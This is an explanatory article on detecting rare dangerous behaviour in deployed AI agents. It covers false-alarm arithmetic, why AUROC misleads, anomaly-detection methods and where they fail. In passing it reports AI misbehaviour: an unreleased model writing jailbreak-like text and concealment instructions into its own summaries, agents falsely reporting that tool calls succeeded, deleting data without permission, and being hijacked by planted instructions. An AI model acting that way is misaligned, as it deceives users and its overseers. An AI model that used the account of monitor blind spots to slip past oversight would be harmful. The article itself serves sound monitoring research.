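# Detecting Rare Dangerous Behaviour in Deployed AI Systems with Few Labelled Incidents

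## Why rare events with few labels are hard to detect

Detecting rare dangerous behaviour in deployed AI systems means searching through a very large number of runs, most of them ordinary, for the few in which a system does serious harm or tries to. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which produce text piece by piece, and agents, which are LLMs that also call tools, run code and change files with little human oversight. Developers test these systems before release, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs will usually not occur in a test of a few thousand, though it will occur in use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which more than a billion users run agents at once and even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures. Volcanologists and hydrologists have faced a similar difficulty for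 much longer, since nobody can collect data on a thousand eruptions of the same volcano.

Suppose an operator has records of ten million agent runs. Staff have confirmed three incidents, which are confirmed cases of the dangerous behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. Seven more runs contain this behaviour, but nobody has found them. The base rate, the share of all runs in which the behaviour occurs, is therefore one in a million. The operator wants a detector that finds those seven runs and catches the next case.

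The public record suggests that dangerous behaviour is rare and that few incidents are documented in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an LLM agent to search public documents for individual incidents described in enough detail to assess. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 21 from recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany models) by the AI developer Anthropic, 3 from a post by OpenAI, and 2 that companies contributed anonymously. METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* is unusual in giving a rate. In internal testing, earlier versions of that model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

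Some rare behaviours are also discovered late. Mediafax reported in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions resembling jailbreaks (text used to get a model to break its rules) into its own working summaries. On 9 August, OpenAI discovered 27 such summaries dating from 18 July 2026. It described the behaviour as extremely rare and warned against treating its published cases as a measure of frequency. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI also acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, and that its monitors may miss misbehaviour that does appear.

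### What a detector has to work with

Detectors work from the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's run. It contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. An operator with access to the model's internals can also record activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while processing an input. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, took one set of activations at each step of an agent's run. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each set holds 8,192 numbers.

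A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations to flag the unsafe ones. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads activations instead of text. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

Detectors are ordinarily trained by supervised learning, in which the builder supplies examples of dangerous and safe behaviour and an algorithm fits a boundary between them. This assumes that future incidents will resemble the labelled ones. Three incidents are weak evidence for that assumption, and even with many labels it fails if the next incident is of a new kind. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tool calls. In the training data, the calls always succeed and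 the conversations that contain them are labelled "safe". At test time, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. Because every tool call in its training data was harmless, the guard model classifies the lie as safe.

A builder can also train a detector without any incidents, by collecting runs that there is good reason to trust, describing what they have in common, and flagging runs that differ greatly from them. The trusted runs must be clean, and varied enough that the detector does not constantly flag harmless new behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif used this approach with customer-service agents. Their trusted runs were 64 successes, which they could identify from the final state of a database without reading the conversations. A real deployment needs a similar downstream check, but none exists for many dangerous behaviours. For example, checking whether the task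 was completed would not reveal that an agent had also leaked a document, since it may do both.

Fully unsupervised detection works from an archive of mixed good and bad runs, with no labels and no trusted subset. It relies on the assumption that dangerous runs are few and look different from the rest. The corpus of Naagarajan and Streif shows why the first part of that assumption matters. Of its 660 runs, 596 were failures, so a method that treated the majority as normal would have treated failure as normal. An operator with ten bad runs in ten million is in a far better position, because ten runs barely move an average. But the method still depends on those ten runs looking different, which their rarity doesn't guarantee.

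Anomaly detection flags cases that differ from a reference set of normal data, without using labelled examples of the event sought. The builder may have vetted the reference data or may only presume that it is mostly harmless. A long-known weakness in computer security is that intruders who can act on the system for long enough may train the detector to treat their activity as normal.

### Unusual, out-of-distribution and dangerous

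Much confusion in this field comes from conflating difference, which anomaly detectors measure, with danger, which operators care about. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) adds to the confusion. Data are OOD when they are unlike the data on which a model or detector was trained, whereas they are "unusual" when they occur rarely in the traffic at hand.

Anomaly detection can raise alarms for rare but valid behaviour, a limitation the Alan Turing Institute lists in its description of the method for AI systems. For example, a user might ask an agent service that normally processes invoices to write a sonnet. The request is unusual in that service's traffic, but it is harmless, and it is not out of distribution for an LLM whose training data contained a lot of verse.

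Feng and colleagues built a test for harmless out-of-distribution (OOD) material by machine-translating safe conversations into Swahili, which their monitors' safety training had not covered. If an operator began receiving thousands of harmless Swahili conversations every day, they would no longer be unusual in its traffic. They would still be harmless, and they would still be OOD for the old detector until somebody retrained it.

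Dangerous behaviour that is neither rare nor unusual is hard for an anomaly detector to catch. An agent may delete a customer's table without permission, using a command that the operator's agents issue hundreds of times a day and that appears throughout the detector's training data. Bad behaviour can also be common. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. An anomaly detector would have been unlikely to flag behaviour that common.

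Unusual behaviour is evidence of danger, but the strength of that evidence depends on the type of behaviour. The false tool report that Feng and colleagues describe is both harmful and out-of-distribution (OOD), so an OOD detector can catch it where the guard model fails. But when an agent stops before finishing its task without saying so, and still answers fluently, the whole run can look ordinary.

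### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most detectors give each run a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which runs go to a reviewer. Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real incidents, so it determines how much of a reviewer's time goes to false alarms.

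If the operator's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags nine of the ten incidents and about 100,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless runs. Only about one in 11,000 flagged runs is a real incident. At five minutes a run, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to read them all.

Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the general relation is

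$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision reaches one half only when the false positive rate F falls to about b times the recall R. For the operator, that is a false positive rate of 0.9 in a million. In the table, recall stays at 90% while the false positive rate decreases.

| False positive rate | False alarms in ten million runs | Incidents caught | Precision |
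|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

This argument is an old one in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Healthy people are so much more common that the false positives far outnumber the true ones. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is, and so guess far too high.

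Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are genuine. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that only to about 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to around 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, the anomaly-based ones missed it by orders of magnitude. A few others came close, but he doubted that their tests were realistic.

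He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, and the weakest concerns the people who read the alarms. He required at least half of all alarms to be genuine, based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this in computer security. An AI company that fears a catastrophe might be willing to read a hundred false alarms for each real one. Its detector could then have a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000, which is still about a hundred times stricter than 1%. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted and complained that the field had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate was.

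Axelsson also applied the formula to runs that raise no alarm. At a base rate of one in a million, a run that the detector passes is almost certainly harmless, even if the detector is useless. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can be 99% accurate while detecting none of the rare events. In the operator's archive, a detector that never fires would be 99.9999% accurate.

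The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per run. If a monitor scores every step of a trajectory and flags the whole run when any step exceeds the threshold, longer runs are more likely to be flagged falsely. If errors at different steps are independent, a false positive rate of one in a million per step becomes about fifty in a million for a run of fifty steps.

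### Why a high AUROC can hide the problem

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

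This definition does not include the base rate. If each of the operator's ten incidents scores above exactly 99.9% of the harmless runs, the AUROC is 0.999, which would look excellent in a results table. But the remaining 0.1% of harmless runs, 10,000 in total, score above every incident, so a reviewer who starts from the highest score reads 10,000 harmless runs before reaching the first incident. The thresholds that could give the operator a precision of one half all lie within the first millionth of the curve's horizontal axis, and that region can contribute at most a millionth to the area.

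Measurements on agents confirm this even at base rates far above one in a million. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors for agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the material they read. One detector, which combined the tools an agent had called with features of its behaviour, reached an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold set on training data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of the other runs. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% are attacks, its precision is 0.004. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the operator's archive would produce about 250,000 false alarms per incident caught.

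Even that understates the uncertainty, because precision also depends on which harmless runs the detector screens. The same detector flagged 11.8% of plainly benign runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 against the plainly benign runs alone and 0.039 against the hard negatives alone. A company whose customers often use the system in unusual but legitimate ways will see precision nearer the lower figure.

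Published tests seldom reveal any of this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent runs and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied that share. Other researchers report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is more informative than AUROC, but they usually fix that rate at 1%, the top row of the table above. Naagarajan and Streif, whose main results allow the monitor to flag 10% of good runs, sensibly conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for review and not replace the review.

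### Testing on three incidents

The operator needs its three confirmed incidents for both training and testing, and three is too few for either. If the operator holds all three back for testing and the detector flags them all, the measured recall is 100%. But a detector with a true recall of 50% would also flag all three one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), and one with a true recall of 37% would do so one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that recall is above about 37%. Flagging five out of five would raise that lower limit to just above 50%. The operator would need 29 incidents and no misses to raise it above 90%.

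Using the incidents for training makes recall even harder to estimate, because a detector's success on its own training examples is weak evidence of its recall on new cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one positive example. For their main results, they chose settings without a separate validation set, because someone with only a handful of misalignment cases could not set any aside. They could still measure how well the probes worked because their stand-in tasks, detecting spam and dishonest answers, had plenty of labelled positives for a test set, which an operator with three incidents would not have.

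The false positive rate is easier to measure, but it takes many harmless runs. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. At 0.4%, ten million runs would produce 40,000 false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless runs with no false alarms. The operator has that many harmless runs and needs to inspect only the runs that the detector flags.

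There is no comparable supply of examples for measuring recall, and the calculation above is optimistic because it treats the three incidents as independent draws from all the incidents that will ever occur. Incidents tend to come in batches with a common cause. For example, the 27 summaries that OpenAI found all came from one internal model, so as test cases they may be worth little more than one. If the three known incidents were noticed because they were obvious, a detector may catch all of them and still miss the seven that nobody has found.

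## How unlabelled data can be scored for unusualness

With so few labelled incidents, the operator can begin with anomaly detection. All anomaly detection methods describe each run as a list of numbers, called features, such as the run's duration, the number of tool calls or the activations at the last step. The methods differ in what counts as unusual.

The choice of what to score matters as much as the algorithm. Textbooks divide anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. A point anomaly is a single case that is odd on its own, such as a run with 40,000 tool calls. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. For example, deleting a table is routine during a scheduled clean-up but alarming when the user asked for a sales summary. A collective anomaly is a group of cases that are each ordinary but odd together, as when an agent opens one customer record after another until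 it has read them all. Scoring one command at a time would miss both the deletion and the reading of every record. To catch them, the operator has to include the user's request among the features and score whole runs, or whole hours of traffic.

### Distance to normal data

The simplest score is the distance from the average normal case, but ordinary distance ignores the fact that features vary by different amounts and tend to move together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. From the reference data the builder computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies jointly. The score of a new case x is

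$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Take two features with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.9, say the number of tool calls and the running time, both rescaled. For a point (a, b) the formula becomes

$$D^2=\frac{a^2-1.8\,ab+b^2}{0.19}$$

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. For (2, 2), D² is 0.8/0.19, or 4.2, so the score is about 2.1. For (2, −2), D² is 15.2/0.19, or 80, so the score is about 8.9. The second score is higher because many tool calls in an unusually short time break the usual pattern, in which runs with many calls are long. If the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, about 12% of normal runs score at least as high as (2, 2), and only about four in a billion billion score at least as high as (2, −2).

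The method assumes that normal data form one elliptical cloud. If they form two separate clusters, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and a case at the mean gets the lowest score even though it resembles neither cluster. Having many features also causes problems. With the 8,192 activations mentioned earlier, Σ has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and a builder with 64 trusted runs cannot invert it without first reducing the number of features or adding a constant to the diagonal.

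Unusualness scores can also fail because the features don't capture the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. Even when some features capture the difference, others can obscure it. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to decide how many of the main directions of variation to keep, but an operator without incidents cannot make that choice.

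Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume that normal data form a single cloud. They score a case x by its distance to the k-th nearest reference case, written Dₖ(x), where the builder picks k. This works badly when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others. Suppose one customer's billing runs lie about 0.1 apart and another customer's research runs lie about 5 apart. A billing run that is 1 away from all the other billing runs is unusual for that customer, but it scores lower than any ordinary research run.

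The local outlier factor (LOF) repairs this by comparing a case with its own neighbourhood. The algorithm finds the k nearest reference cases of x, the set Nₖ(x), and estimates the density around x as

$$\rho_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\{D_k(o),\,\lVert x-o\rVert\}\right]^{-1}$$

It does the same for each neighbour o and averages the ratios:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

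The maximum in the first formula keeps very small distances from making the estimate erratic. A score near 1 means that the area around x is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. An ordinary research run scores about 1, while the stray billing run scores about 10 because its surroundings are ten times sparser than its neighbours' surroundings.

Both scores depend heavily on the space in which the builder measures distance. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied the same nearest-neighbour score to the same photographs, using features from three pretrained networks. The AUROC for telling wildlife photographs from a general photo collection was 0.48 with one network, 0.88 with another and 0.99 with the third.

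### Random cuts and learned boundaries

An isolation forest uses no distances. It rests on the observation that random cuts separate an odd case from the rest sooner than they separate an ordinary one. With the usual settings, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw 256 reference cases at random.
2. Pick a feature at random, pick a random value between its minimum and maximum, and divide the cases at that value.
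3. Repeat within each part until every case stands alone or the tree is eight cuts deep.
4. Build 100 such trees and compute h(x), the average number of cuts that it takes to isolate x, with an estimate of the remaining cuts wherever a tree stopped early.

The score is

$$s(x)=2^{-h(x)/c}$$

where c is the average number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A case that needs an average number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores 0.76.

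The method is fast and handles features on different scales, but each cut uses only one feature. The point (2, −2) in the earlier example has two ordinary values, so no single cut can isolate it. Having many features is a worse problem. A case passes through at most 800 cuts across 100 trees, so if only one of 8,192 activations reveals an incident, there is roughly a 90% chance that none of those cuts uses it.

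Other methods fit a boundary around the reference data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) transforms each case by a function φ and looks for a plane that separates the transformed cases from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,\rho}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ \rho-w\cdot\varphi(x_i)\}$$

The score is ρ − w·φ(x), which is positive outside the boundary, and ν caps the share of the n reference cases that may fall outside. The usual choice of φ has a length scale. If it is too short, the boundary fits tightly around each reference case and new harmless runs fall outside. If it is too long, the boundary encloses wide empty regions where incidents may lie. Normal data alone give little guidance on which length scale will catch the incidents.

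Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a neural network φ with weights W to map all reference cases close to a fixed centre c. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\varphi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

and scores a new case by its squared distance from c. A network that outputs c for every input satisfies this objective perfectly and detects nothing. Builders prevent such a total collapse by restricting the network's design, for instance by removing its constant terms. But the training still rewards the network for discarding differences between cases, and it may discard the difference that marks an incident.

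### Reconstruction and likelihood

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers, z = e(x), and then tries to rebuild the case from them. Training on normal data teaches it to rebuild normal cases, and the score is the error that remains:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-d(e(x))\rVert^2$$

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) uses this kind of score to search for rare signals in particle physics, with an autoencoder trained only on background events.

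For the two correlated features from earlier, the best linear autoencoder with a single number in the middle keeps only a point's position along the diagonal where the features are equal. It rebuilds (2, 2) exactly, for an error of 0, and rebuilds (2, −2) as (0, 0), for an error of 8. But it also rebuilds (20, 20) exactly, even though that run's feature values are ten times as large as those of (2, 2) and its Mahalanobis distance is about 20.5. An autoencoder can therefore miss incidents whose features have extreme values but keep their usual relationship to each other.

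Likelihood-based methods train a model to assign a probability, or for continuous data a probability density, to each case, and treat unlikely cases as anomalous. A normalizing flow does this by means of an invertible network f that turns the data into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, whose density p_Z is known:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

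The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For text, the equivalent score is perplexity, which Feng and colleagues tested alongside Mahalanobis distance as a companion to a guard model. An LLM reads a text of T tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a probability given those before it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

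If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity can detect contextual anomalies because each probability depends on the preceding text, but averaging can hide a single unlikely token. In a run of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 2, replacing one token with another that had a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to about 2.03.

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared 14 methods on 47 tabular datasets. They trained each method on half of the normal cases and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. The table gives the results for the methods described here and for principal component analysis (PCA), a linear relative of the autoencoder.

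| Method | Mean AUROC | Share of datasets on which it ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow likelihood | 0.858 | 6% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 21% |
| PCA | 0.772 | 45% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.769 | 49% |
| One-class SVM | 0.656 | 77% |

The ranking is of limited use to an operator because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over these datasets, which required labels that the operator doesn't have. The reference data were also built to contain no anomalies. Results were much weaker on numerical representations of text. Across four text datasets, the best of the seven methods tried reached an AUROC of 0.76 on one and between 0.54 and 0.65 on the others.

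### Setting a threshold without incidents

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of incidents. The operator fits the model on part of the normal data, scores the rest, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these held-out cases exceeds it. Feng and colleagues allowed 1% of safe conversations to exceed theirs, or about 22 of the 2,160 in their held-out set. The held-out cases must be new to the model because a model fits its training data slightly too well. Training cases would score as too normal, which would make the threshold too low and cause more false alarms than intended.

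Low false positive rates require a lot of held-out data. If the operator uses the highest of n held-out scores as its threshold, a new normal case from the same distribution has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of exceeding it. With 2,160 held-out conversations, that chance is about one in 2,000. A rate of one in a million requires about a million held-out cases, or statistical extrapolation beyond the highest observed score.

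This procedure sets the false positive rate but does not control recall. It also assumes that future normal traffic will resemble past normal traffic. The Alan Turing Institute warns that anomaly detection may work poorly on systems with seasonal patterns or high natural variability. A new version of the monitored model can also shift every score. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. This is sensible, but if a reviewer mistakes an incident for a harmless anomaly, the detector learns to ignore similar incidents.

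### When the reference data contain incidents

The operator's archive holds seven incidents that nobody has found, and a model fitted to the archive treats them as normal. How much this matters depends on the method and on the number of incidents. Suppose that a share ε of the reference data consists of incidents at the point (2, −2) in the example above. They pull the mean towards themselves and, more importantly, inflate the variance in their direction. With 1% of incidents, the score of (2, −2) falls from 8.9 to 6.6. With 5% it falls to 3.9, and with 10% to 2.8, hardly above the 2.2 that the harmless point (2, 2) then receives. Moving the incidents further out barely helps, because a group of identical cases making up a share ε of the data can never score above

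$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

This ceiling is 3 when incidents make up 10% of runs and 1,000 when they make up one in a million, so ten incidents in ten million runs do not damage a Mahalanobis score.

Nearest-neighbour scores are more fragile. If the archive contains a batch of 27 near-identical incidents and k is 10, every new incident of that kind has ten close neighbours and scores as normal, however large the rest of the archive is. An autoencoder or a likelihood model with enough capacity can likewise memorise a small batch and score similar incidents as normal.

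Contamination can also lead to a badly placed threshold, even when it doesn't affect the scores. Suppose the ten incidents have the ten highest scores in the archive, which is the best possible ranking. An operator who wants one false alarm in ten million runs, and believes the archive is clean, will set the threshold just below the highest score and miss nine of the ten incidents. The problem becomes serious once the target false positive rate is as low as the share of incidents in the data, and operators tend to choose rates that low because higher ones produce too many false alarms.

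A common remedy is to fit the model, set aside the highest-scoring 1% of the reference data, refit on the remainder and have somebody inspect what was removed. This works if the incidents stood out in the first fit, but it misses a batch of incidents that already looked normal. It also removes rare harmless runs, so similar runs will later raise false alarms.

### When foreign data look more likely than normal data

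More data or better features might cure the weaknesses described so far, but a 2018 result on image models suggested a worse one. A model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that difference makes the likelihood of a typical house number about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits,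 at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

Several explanations have been proposed. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is particularly common when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. Images of house numbers, for example, have large smooth areas where neighbouring pixels are easy to predict. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failure to models that do not match the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with very few cases near the middle will still peak there. Either mechanism would matter for agents. A run made up of repeated boilerplate can have a very low perplexity, whatever the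 agent did in it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that detectors had been asking for the wrong thing. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and unit variance, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it (the square root of 3,072), because there is vastly more room out there. A case at the centre is therefore both the likeliest point and a bizarre one. They proposed flagging a batch of M cases when its average log-likelihood is too far from the normal average in either direction:

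$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-H\,\right|>\epsilon$$

Here H is the average of −log p over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly drew random batches of size M from held-out normal data and took the 99th percentile of the resulting deviations.

For the photographs and house numbers, this test flagged 42% of foreign batches of two images and all foreign batches of ten, while flagging 1% of normal batches. It failed where foreign and normal data had the same likelihoods. One model trained on clothing gave letters of the alphabet almost exactly the likelihoods it gave clothing, and the test caught 1% of letter batches even at 25 images per batch. The test is also harder to apply to rare incidents, because every image in these foreign batches was foreign. An operator with one bad run among a million good ones can only test that run alone or in a larger batch, where the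 harmless runs will dilute it. The test is better suited to collective anomalies, such as a sudden influx of strange traffic.

### Whether low density means anything

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, went further and supposed that the model had learned the true density exactly. Even then, they argued, which cases count as low-density depends on how somebody chose to write the data down. If f is an invertible change of description, the density changes according to

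$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

so it falls wherever f spreads points apart and rises wherever f crowds them together.

Suppose run durations in minutes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one, so their density is e^(−x). A run of 0.01 minutes has a density of 0.99, close to the maximum, and a run of 5 minutes has a density of 0.007, so the long run looks like the anomaly. Engineers often record the logarithm of the duration instead, which changes the density to x·e^(−x). This is 0.0099 for the short run and 0.034 for the long one, so the short run is now more anomalous, even though taking the logarithm neither adds nor removes information.

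Le Lan and Dinh proved that this freedom is nearly total. Under mild conditions, for any strictly positive ranking of cases, an invertible change of description that alters only one feature can make the densities follow that ranking. They also proved that one can swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution, provided there are two or more features. Typicality tests have the same problem, because one can always map the data to a uniform distribution, in which every case has the same density and is perfectly typical.

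Le Lan and Dinh point out that the features a detector uses have usually been chosen for reasons unrelated to detection, since camera sensors, image formats and downsampling all transform the data before it reaches the detector. Their theorems show that density alone can't define an anomaly, but density in well-chosen features may still track what people care about. The argument applies less directly to text, because a language model assigns probabilities to discrete sequences, and renaming the sequences doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices still matter for text, such as how a tokeniser divides it and whether two phrasings with the same meaning count as one outcome or two.

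### What normal data alone can teach

Learning theory also addresses this limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a training procedure that sees only normal data is guaranteed to produce a good detector. The paper considers a family of possible worlds, each with its own distributions of normal and foreign data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable for that family if one procedure, given more and more normal data, approaches the lowest error its type of detector can achieve in each world.

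Detection is not learnable if the family contains every possible world, because in some worlds the same input can come from either the normal or the foreign distribution. An operator whose features record only the command an agent issued has this problem, since the same deletion command appears in both harmless and harmful runs.

Even when normal and foreign data don't overlap, detection may not be learnable, because the observed normal data don't determine whether the gap between two cases belongs to the normal distribution or the foreign one. Fang and colleagues showed that for detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also proved a more useful result for bounded features and a finite number of possible normal distributions. In that case, detection is learnable if and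 only if, for each normal distribution, a single detector can come close to both the lowest false-alarm error and the lowest miss error, whatever the foreign distribution is. They concluded that we should not expect any OOD detector to work universally.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked which extra assumptions would make detection learnable. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may differ from world to world. Even then, and with any type of detector allowed, it is not enough that normal and foreign cases do not overlap. But detection becomes learnable if every foreign case lies more than a known distance τ from all normal territory. Their procedure accepts a case only if it is not foreign in any world consistent with the data. Under the distance assumption, this means accepting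 any case within τ of a reference case, which is the nearest-neighbour rule from earlier. If normal territory also has a known maximum width, the amount of data needed can be fixed in advance. Detection is also learnable if the probability densities are smooth and there is no overlap.

These are worst-case results over families of worlds, so a given detector may still do well on a given stream of traffic. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this sort. An operator has to ask whether its own incidents have them too. A jailbreak in an invented cipher may well lie far from all normal traffic, but a deletion that differs from a routine one only because nobody requested it will not, unless some feature records whether there was a request.

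### Choosing features for the danger

Most methods for addressing these limits use outside knowledge. One is to score a case by the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is a second density that describes the background or a guess at what anomalies look like. Changing how the data is described multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection no longer applies. They consider such ratios more promising for this reason, but note that someone has to supply q. Corrections for simplicity can work the same way, with a general-purpose file compressor as q. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that ratios, simplicity corrections and typicality tests all still reduce what the model has learned to one or a few summary numbers.

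Another reply is that the problem comes from using raw pixels. Kim and colleagues found that likelihood rarely fails in this way on tabular data, which they attribute to fewer features, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. However, they count a failure only if most competing methods do clearly better, so a dataset on which likelihood ranks anomalies as more normal than normal cases can pass if the competitors also do poorly. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends a simple safeguard of reducing the number of dimensions and comparing the deep model with a plain Gaussian that has a full covariance matrix, which amounts to checking it against Mahalanobis distance.

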